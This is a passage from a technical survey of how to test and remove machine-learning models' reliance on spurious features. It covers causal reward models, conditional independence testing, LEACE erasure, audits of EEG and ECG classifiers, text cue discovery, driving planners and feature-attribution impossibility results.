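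Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem for spurious attributes that nobody has recorded. It uses several human raters and keeps the hidden variables that influence all of them. The theorem assumes that no spurious feature influences every rater, so it does not apply if all the raters prefer longer answers.

### How causal reward models perform

Ng and colleagues tested the first theorem on simulated data with a two-valued S and normal noise. They measured how well the learned block and C predict each other, and the average R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.83. They attribute the shortfall to imperfect optimisation and limited data. In a setting like this, hidden variables that fit equally well but are not invariant could also contribute. Because Ng and colleagues wrote the simulation, they could have changed S in individual cases and checked whether the learned block changed, but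 they report only the R².

They then built a reward model called CARD, which uses BERT to turn a text into hidden variables and scores only the block that is meant to be free of the spurious attribute. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to many of the preferred answers in the training data, and varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data weakened and eventually reversed this pattern. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the test sets:

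| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier method that penalises dependence on the attribute | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD relied much less on the spurious features than the ordinary model did, although 60% is not far above chance. CARD also seems not to have fully separated the hidden variables. When a reward model was trained only on the supposedly spurious block, its lowest accuracy on the shoe reviews was still 53%. If that block had contained only the mentions of colour and size, the model would have been wrong almost every time once the pattern reversed.

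*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines causal invariance as statistical independence between the reward and the non-causal features, but describes it as insensitivity to those features. In the XOR example, the output is independent of a feature but still sensitive to it. The paper's model, CausalRM, splits a text's representation into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. Training includes a penalty that makes a second predictor fail to predict human preferences from the non-causal part. This penalty has the same weakness as the one Jacobsen and colleagues used on digits. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the penalty pushes information about length out of the non-causal part and may push it into the causal part.

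CausalRM nevertheless did better than the alternatives. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, it chose the preferred answer in 85.6% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. On unfamiliar dialogues, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Its average reward was also nearly constant across answers of different lengths. This result compares groups of answers, so it does not show how the reward would change if someone lengthened a particular answer.

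A second test is better evidence about reliance. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of each kind of answer. CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, and the ordinary model's was 11.4 points lower.

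Another approach is to construct the counterfactual cases. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one intended respect, such as factual accuracy. They then trained their reward model, Crome, to prefer the better version. They also matched pairs of existing answers with an unrelated question and trained Crome to score both answers equally. Neither answer addresses the new question, so any difference in score would have to come from incidental features.

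On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, one version of Crome reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training examples. Srivastava and colleagues then altered the test inputs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat the other two models on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy still fell by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM, so much of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewriting is imperfect, because a rewrite that improves a text in one respect can change it in others.

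### Testing independence with limited data

Even if independence were enough, an auditor would have to establish it from a finite sample. A test may find no significant difference because the sample is too small. Suppose a network flags 50% of films without the marker and 60% of films with it. With 100 films in each group, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference only about 30% of the time.

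When the theory requires independence given the label, the auditor can split the data by label and test each group. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that this works in principle for any discrete conditioning variable. Some tests limit false alarms at every sample size and detect any dependence given enough data.

Conditional independence is much harder to test when the conditioning variable is continuous, such as the severity of a disease measured on a fine scale. No two patients have exactly the same severity, so the auditor must compare patients whose severity is merely similar. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no general test can do this reliably. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution with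 conditional independence, it also detects conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the continuous distribution.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two measurements, A and B, each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a number C plus their own noise. A and B are strongly correlated, but they are independent given C because the shared digit explains the whole correlation, even though C seems unrelated to either. For any given test and any conditionally dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent one with a hidden link of this sort that the test cannot distinguish from it.

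Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. They limit false alarms for each distribution only in the long run, and no single sample size is large enough for all distributions. Sutherland proves that any such test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects some dependent distributions barely more than 5% of the time, even with unlimited data. This result is less severe than Shah and Peters' theorem, because Sutherland also constructs a test of this kind that detects every dependent distribution more than 5% of the time, with a detection rate that approaches 100% when the dependence is strong enough.

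An auditor can avoid these limits by making further assumptions, for example that the distribution of outputs changes smoothly with severity, or that the distribution of one variable given severity is known. He, Pogodin and colleagues find more ordinary reasons why common tests fail. These tests first estimate how each of the two tested variables depends on the conditioning variable, and errors in those estimates can look like dependence between the two. Some tests also average the remaining association over all values of the conditioning variable. If the marker raises a network's output for mild cases and lowers it equally for severe ones, the average can be zero even though the marker affects the output in both groups.

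### Removing a feature from a layer's averages

A designer can try to impose independence on a layer instead of testing for it. *LEACE* (2023) edits a layer's activations as little as possible while preventing every linear predictor from detecting a chosen feature. The guarantee holds because no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the feature.

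Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's average activations. By Jensen's inequality, its loss on the group is at least the loss from always giving that average output. If both groups have the same average activations, that output is the same constant for both.

Equal averages are a much weaker condition than independence. If an activation is always 0 without the marker, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when the marker is present, its average is 0 in both cases. LEACE would leave this activation unchanged, but its square is 1 when the marker is present and 0 otherwise. LEACE would also make no change to the layer with two binary numbers that differ exactly when the marker is present, because each number has the same average with and without the marker. A later layer can still recover the marker by combining the two numbers.

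LEACE can even create an association between an activation and the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of films, and a layer has two activations, one for the opacity (1 if present, 0 if not) and one for the hospital. The average opacity activation is 0.5 at the first hospital and 0.18 at the second. LEACE makes the hospital activation constant and equalises the averages by subtracting 0.16 from the opacity activation at the first hospital and adding 0.16 at the second. Among sick patients, the average opacity activation was 0.9 at both hospitals before the edit, but afterwards it is 0.74 at the first and 1.06 at the second. The opacity activation now takes four different values, so it is enough to identify the hospital of every film.

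*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the feature and the label are associated. In the hospital example, suppose that after an edit, sick patients have the same average activation a at both hospitals, and healthy patients have the same average activation b. The overall averages are then 0.5a + 0.5b at the first hospital and 0.1a + 0.9b at the second. These are equal only if a = b, and then no linear predictor can detect the disease either.

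They then tested LEACE on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the feature to hide. After the edit, the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a predictor that saw only the activations guessed it less well than one that saw only the diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear predictors had lost, and left about as much information about the chest tube within each diagnosis as the original method did.

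*LEACE* also assumes that a model can use a feature only if its output has mutual information with that feature. The XOR example is an exception, because the output has no mutual information with Z but changes whenever Z does. If a layer's only activation is Z XOR U, that activation is already statistically independent of Z, so erasure methods have nothing to remove. Every later output that depends on the activation still depends on Z.

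## Testing a trained model for reliance on a spurious feature

Comparisons between groups don't bound how much a network relies on the feature, so an auditor has to change something and see how the network responds. The auditor can change how often the feature accompanies the label in the test data, the feature itself in individual inputs, or the network's activations. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) does all three with networks that read electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) and heart (ECG). A large pretrained encoder turns each recording into a list of activations, and a small linear classifier, called the head, predicts the diagnosis from them. The head may rely on traces of how the recording was made, such as the model of the device.

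An audit along these lines has seven steps:

| Step | What the auditor chooses | What the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the feature to test | Why it counts as spurious, the smallest effect that matters and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy | Judgement about the task |
| 2. Check the data | How many cases to require for each combination of feature and label | Counts |
| 3. Probe the layer for the feature | The kind of probe | Usable information |
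| 4. Reverse the association between feature and label | The strength of the reversal and a head to compare with | Ancillarity of the output given the label |
| 5. Change the feature in individual inputs | How to make the edit and who checks that the true label stays the same | Intervention on the input |
| 6. Remove the feature from the layer | Which directions to remove | Intervention on the activations |
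| 7. Check the removal | How many random removals to compare it with | Intervention, plus a rough check that the layer is still sufficient for the label |

### Declarations and data

Declaring a feature spurious is a decision about the task, and it affects how far a remedy should go. Mussabayeva and colleagues treat the reference electrode of an EEG as a near nuisance, because software can change the reference in a recording without changing the patient or the diagnosis. They treat the ECG device as confounded, because different devices recorded different kinds of patients, so removing everything that distinguishes the devices could also remove information about the patients' hearts. For the ECG tests, they declared in advance that an effect below 0.01 AUROC would not count as reliance and that a remedy could lower AUROC by at most 0.01.

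The data must contain every combination of feature and label that the test needs. If all sick patients' films had the hospital marker and no healthy patients' films did, reweighting the films could not show what the network does with a marked film from a healthy patient.

Rare combinations cause a milder version of this problem. In 1,000 images of the coloured shapes, colour agrees with the label in about 950 and disagrees in about 50. Reversing the association means counting each disagreeing image 19 times as much as before and each agreeing image 1/19 as much. The reversed score is then about as precise as one from 55 equally weighted images. In the main ECG test, each test set had at least 83 recordings for every combination of device and diagnosis, and the reversed scores were at least as precise as scores from 756 equally weighted recordings.

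Repeated recordings of the same person also make a dataset look larger than it is. One EEG benchmark had 15,312 test trials from only four people. Mussabayeva and colleagues calculated that treating the trials as independent would make the uncertainty intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow.

### What the probe can and cannot tell

The probing step uses a linear probe to estimate usable information. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared these estimates with each encoder's performance on recordings from unfamiliar settings, another common test for shortcuts. On the EEG benchmark, the encoder with the most usable information about the recording setup (0.97 bits) had the second-lowest AUROC (0.55) of eight encoders in unfamiliar setups. On the ECG benchmark, the encoder with the least usable information about the hospital site (0.007 bits) had the lowest AUROC at unfamiliar sites (0.71), while the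 one with the most (0.34 bits) reached 0.87.

An auditor who had seen only one of these benchmarks could have misjudged the other, so the audit's conclusion never depends on the probe alone.

### Reversing the association

The next step compares two heads on the same frozen encoder. The exposed head learns from data in which the feature is associated with the label. The control head learns from the same recordings, reweighted to make the feature and the label independent, so the feature is ancillary for the label in its training data. Both heads stay fixed after training.

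Both heads then classify the same test recordings, which are weighted in two ways. Each recording's weight is the desired share of its label-feature combination divided by that combination's actual share. The aligned weights reproduce the association that the exposed head learned from, and the reversed weights invert it. The overall share of each label and each feature value stays the same.

Write A(f) for the score of a head f. Its loss under reversal is

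D(f) = A_aligned(f) − A_reversed(f)

and the excess vulnerability is

G = D(exposed head) − D(control head)

Mussabayeva and colleagues use AUROC as the score, but the calculation also works with accuracy. Suppose that, for the coloured shapes, the exposed head follows colour and the control head follows shape:

| Head | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, reversed | Loss D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, follows colour | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
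| Control, follows shape | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The excess vulnerability is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90. On an ordinary test with data like the training data, the exposed head would have scored five percentage points higher than the other head.

The control head is needed because reweighting can change how hard the test is. Suppose one ECG device is used in an emergency ward, where sick patients are severely ill and easy to diagnose. Giving less weight to sick patients from that ward lowers the score of any head that uses the heart signal, even one that ignores the device. Subtracting the control head's drop in score from the other head's drop removes the part that both share.

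Reweighting still compares groups, because a head's weighted score depends only on how its outputs are distributed within each combination of label and feature. If the output is independent of the feature given the label, which is the condition that counterfactual invariance implies for X-rays, then D is zero. But a D of zero does not prove invariance. D would also be zero for the earlier network that flags films with either a marker or the patient's name on the right, but not both, even though removing a marker always reverses that network's output.

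### A shortcut planted in brain recordings

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the audit on a shortcut they had created. They took recordings labelled normal or abnormal and computed a version of each with three different references. For the exposed head, 60% of the abnormal recordings and about 7% of the normal ones used the same reference. They repeated the experiment with each reference as the shortcut. The test set had 185 recordings.

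With one type of encoder, the exposed head's AUROC was 0.84 under the aligned weights, 0.73 with no association and 0.61 under the reversed weights. The control head's AUROC was 0.77 in all three cases. The excess vulnerability was 0.20 to 0.22 across the two types of encoder tested.

Each recording exists in three versions, one for each reference, so the reference could also be changed without changing the patient's brain activity. In one clear example, the exposed head gave a normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the shortcut reference, but 14% and 19% with the other two. The control head's probabilities for that recording were all between 32% and 36%.

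Changing the reference changed the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of recordings and the control head's for 13.8%. The control head's AUROC did not vary with the association, so that head passes the group test but still responds to the feature in individual recordings. Some of the decisions may have changed only because a small shift in probability crossed the 50% threshold.

### Removing what the head relies on

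If the excess vulnerability is large enough, the auditor looks for the part of the layer responsible and removes it. In the notation of Mussabayeva and colleagues, an activation vector h becomes

T(h) = h − W⁺UUᵀW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The columns of U are the directions to remove.

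For the brain recordings, they found U by averaging how each version differed from the mean of its recording's three versions. Three versions give at most two independent directions of difference. Each heart recording had only one version, so they first subtracted the average activations for each diagnosis, then trained a probe to identify the device and removed the probe's direction. Without the subtraction, the probe could have used signs of disease to identify the device, and removing its direction would have deleted those signs.

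They accept a removal only if it passes two tests. It must reduce the excess vulnerability more than every random removal of the same number of directions, of which they tried 10 for each EEG encoder and 100 for each ECG encoder. The loss in ordinary performance must also stay within the declared margin, even at the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval. The results were:

| Encoder | G before | G after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
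|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, trained on the diagnosis | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Remedy certified |
| EEG, also trained to rebuild its input | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Remedy certified |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Remedy certified |
| ECGFounder, other device pair | 0.00007 | Not needed | Not needed | No reliance |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Remedy refused |

For the second EEG encoder, a newly trained probe identified the reference 92% of the time before the removal and 36% afterwards, close to the 33% expected by chance. Ordinary performance hardly changed, so the usual tests could not have revealed that the head had been using those two directions.

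The certification rule does not test whether the exposed head still works after the removal, because the "ordinary AUROC" it uses for the ECG encoders is the control head's score when device and diagnosis are independent. Suppose a layer stores colour and shape as separate activations and the exposed head uses only colour. Removing colour brings the excess vulnerability to zero and leaves the control head at 90%, so the remedy passes, but the exposed head now performs at chance. This did not happen in the certified cases, where the exposed head's AUROC stayed close to the control head's after the removal. An auditor who intends to keep the exposed head should also check its score.

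### Results on ordinary hospital data

The ECG results come from 8,888 recordings made with two devices at one site. The choice of device could serve as an unplanted shortcut, because 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other.

With ECGFounder, an encoder pretrained on more than ten million recordings, the exposed head's AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.878 under reversal, and the control head's fell from 0.936 to 0.895. More than half of the exposed head's drop would therefore have occurred without the association in its training data. Removing one direction eliminated 91% of the difference between the two drops.

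The second encoder, CLEF-Small, was more than twice as vulnerable, even though a probe identified the device less well from its activations (an AUROC of 0.90 within each diagnosis, compared with 0.96 for ECGFounder). Removing one direction eliminated 63% of the excess, more than any of the random removals did, but it lowered AUROC by 0.039, almost four times the margin. After the removal, both heads did better under the reversed weights than under the aligned ones. The direction evidently carried information about disease as well as the device, so Mussabayeva and colleagues rejected this fix.

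"Device" here stands for everything that differed between the two groups of recordings, including the patients themselves, so neither result shows that a network responds to the hardware itself. A head given only each patient's age, sex and year of recording had an excess vulnerability of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's.

The test found no reliance for two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated. This is a useful check that reweighting does not produce reliance where there was no association to learn. But a finding of no reliance depends on the declared effect size. When Mussabayeva and colleagues repeated the main ECGFounder test on recordings whose labels people had checked, the excess vulnerability was 0.0022. Its confidence interval lay entirely above zero, yet under the rule this would count as no reliance because the effect is below 0.01. They treat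 the result as a secondary check because one combination in that subset had only seven recordings in a test set.

The audit also applies to heads that the auditors trained themselves. To test a classifier already in use, they would need a comparable control, which requires access to the encoder and suitable training data.

### Finding cues and editing them out

This procedure tests only features that someone has named, so a shortcut nobody suspects goes untested. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of the search for such shortcuts. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

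They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns remained. Several measured how many words the two sentences share, which is associated with implication, and others detected negation, which is associated with contradiction.

Ravuru and Srivastava first screen each cue on counter-examples, which are texts that contain the cue but whose true label is not the one it usually accompanies. For example, the second sentence in a pair might contain "never" without contradicting the first. A classifier that relies on "never" should still answer "contradiction" more often on such pairs than on pairs without the cue. This again compares groups, and the pairs with the cue may differ from the others in other ways.

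For each cue that passes the screening, a language model rewrites the text to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. The program that detects the cue confirms that it is gone, and a different language model checks that the relation is preserved. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

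They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It had one of the strongest associations with its label in the data, multiplying that label's odds by about ten, but neither model passed the threshold for relying on it.

On two datasets of film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 cues tested, although words that express sentiment were strongly associated with the label. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewrite would replace a word like "wonderful" with other praise. The result suggests that the classifier responded to the praise rather than the particular word. If the edits had deleted "wonderful", the probability of a positive label might have fallen for a legitimate reason.

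The conclusion therefore depends on the quality of the edits. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The other six had changed it, so the probability should fall for those texts. If it fell by 50 points for each, those six alone would lower the average by three points, which is the threshold for reliance. By default, the edits also remove several cues at once when a text contains more than one, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one cue.

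A short program can count words or detect negation, but it cannot reliably recognise a topic or a writing style, so it cannot be used to test whether a model relies on those cues.

Images are harder to edit cleanly. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, call a feature task-relevant if changing it can change the true label. They call it spurious if changing it cannot affect the true label but shifts the network's score by more than a set amount. They change features by adjusting one internal setting of an image generator at a time. For example, changing the eyebrows sometimes made a network that detects glasses give a wrong answer.

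But one setting can affect several things in the picture. The settings scored 0.75 on a measure of how well they separate features, where 1 is perfect. A setting that adds glasses, for example, may also alter the eyebrows or nearby shading. In such cases, Chen and colleagues classify the setting as task-relevant and ignore the side effects, so they could miss a network that responds to the shading.

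### Why influence and stability flag the wrong objects

Even a clean edit shows only that a feature influences the output, and features relevant to the task should influence it. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in driving planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car and produce a list of detected objects along the way. Removing one object from the list and recalculating the path shows how much that object influences the plan, but not whether the planner should respond to it, as it should to the car ahead but not to a mailbox.

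To test ways of telling them apart, Guo and colleagues built 400 simulated scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate shortcuts. The planner braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The table shows how well four rules found the objects that the planner wrongly relied on. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were among these, and recall is the share of these that the rule flagged.

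| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It has a large influence on the plan | 34% | 92% |
| Its influence is large and its type's influence varies between conditions | 11% | 20% |
| It could not physically affect the car | 19% | 91% |
| It has a large influence and could not physically affect the car | 95% | 89% |

Influence alone also flagged cars and pedestrians that the planner was right to avoid. Testing for stable influence did even worse. It flagged pedestrians because the planner was rightly more cautious around them at night, and it missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in all conditions. The third rule flagged trees that the planner already ignored.

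The physical criterion specifies the task content by using an object's position, speed and type, and the detector's confidence, to determine whether the object could matter. It succeeds here partly because the simulated planner brakes for objects in or entering its path, and the criterion relies on the same geometry. On a real road, it might wrongly exclude a parked van that a child could step out from behind. It also cannot detect that a planner brakes for the car ahead because of the car's colour, since it never flags an object that could physically matter.

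Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, an existing planner, on 81 moments of real driving. Removing an object that could matter changed the plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the plan's size, compared with 0.005 for an object that could not. But the most influential irrelevant object in each scene changed the plan by 0.048 on average, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of occasionally severe reliance. They are comparing the largest effect among dozens of irrelevant objects with the average effect of relevant ones, which makes the reliance look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

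They also found that an audit can be circular. Suppose an auditor repairs a planner by deleting every object that the physical criterion marks as irrelevant, then tests the repair by deleting the same objects again. The plan cannot change, so the repair gets a perfect score even if the criterion is wrong. Guo and colleagues avoided this by inserting new irrelevant objects. On that test, deleting the objects flagged by the fourth rule raised the simulated planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means that new objects have no effect. Deleting everything that the physical criterion marked as irrelevant gave a stability of 0.99, but it removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

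### Comparing sensitivity across environments

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, try to separate causal from spurious features without a physical criterion, by using data from several environments such as hospitals. They pick one environment as the reference. For every other environment e, they replace a feature j in each input with values drawn from the reference environment and record the average absolute change in the model's output, S_j(e). The normalised sensitivity ratio is

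NSR_j = Var(S_j) / Mean(S_j)²

where the variance and the mean run over the environments other than the reference.

They prove that for linear models this ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. The proof requires at least three environments, causal features with the same distribution in all of them, and spurious features whose averages differ from the reference by unequal amounts.

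The size of the model's weight on a feature does not affect the ratio, because doubling the weight doubles every S_j(e), which multiplies both the variance and the squared mean by four. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as a strength, since the ratio can detect a spurious feature with a small weight. But it also means that, for a linear model, the ratio shows that the feature's distribution shifts between environments, not how much the model relies on the feature. A feature whose distribution shifts in this way is not ancillary for the family indexed by the environment.

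The conditions can easily fail in hospital data. Suppose 50%, 30% and 10% of patients are sick at three hospitals, and an opacity appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Opacities then appear in 50%, 34% and 18% of films. If the third hospital is the reference and a linear model gives the opacity a weight w, replacing the opacity feature changes the output by an average of 0.50w at the first hospital and 0.40w at the second, so the ratio is about 0.013. Suppose also that each hospital puts a marker on exactly half of its films, choosing sick patients more often. If the marker has weight w′, replacing it changes the output by an average of 0.50w′ at both the first and second hospitals, so its ratio is zero. The method would therefore classify the opacity as spurious and the marker as causal.

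Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that causal features can look spurious when they shift between environments. They also show that the ratio is always zero with only two environments, and that halving an already small shift divides the ratio by about 16.

In simulations that met the conditions, the method separated the two kinds of feature perfectly. Its results on real data were much weaker. In a bike-rental dataset, eight of the 12 features were classed as causal using domain knowledge. The better versions of the method picked out the seven features they ranked as most likely to be causal, and on average 75% of these were in that group, compared with 67% for a random choice. On a wine dataset the figures were 57% and 55%. The bike data did not meet the conditions, because temperature was one of the causal features and its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

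### Why feature attributions cannot settle the question

Many practitioners look for spurious features with attribution methods, which give each input feature a share of the credit for one output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at this task. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

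- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

As a small example of what goes wrong, suppose z is 1 if a film has a marker and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if it has an opacity and 0 otherwise. One network outputs z·u and another outputs z·(1 − u). The film being examined has both a marker and an opacity, and the baseline film has neither.

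With a single baseline, SHAP averages two effects: that of adding the marker before the opacity and that of adding it after. These effects are 0 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 0 in the second, so the marker's attribution is ½ for both networks. Integrated Gradients also gives ½ for both. But removing the marker from this film changes the first network's output from 1 to 0 and doesn't change the second's.

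The theorem concerns networks whose output near the input in question is either flat or sensitive to a feature. Take any rule that reads the attributions and decides which kind of network it is. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability with which it recognises a sensitive network, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it recognises a flat one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

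A coin toss already achieves equality, with ½ for both.

The proof uses the network's behaviour away from the input being explained. Suppose the feature is the marker's brightness, with a value of 1 in this film and 0 in the baseline. We can make the output flat or steep around 1, then bend it somewhere between 0 and 1 so that the total difference from the baseline takes any value we choose. Two networks can therefore have the same attribution even if one is flat around 1 and the other is steep. Large enough ReLU networks can represent these bent functions, so the theorem applies to them.

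This worst-case result does not show that attributions fail on the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked whether the attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

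Their alternative is to change the feature directly and run the network again, as many times as necessary. For the hospital marker, an auditor can replace the corner of each marked film with the same corner from many unmarked films and record the outputs. This would expose the network that combines the marker with the position of the patient's name, even if the auditor had never considered the name. The method can require far more runs when the auditor does not know which features to change together, since 20 features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.
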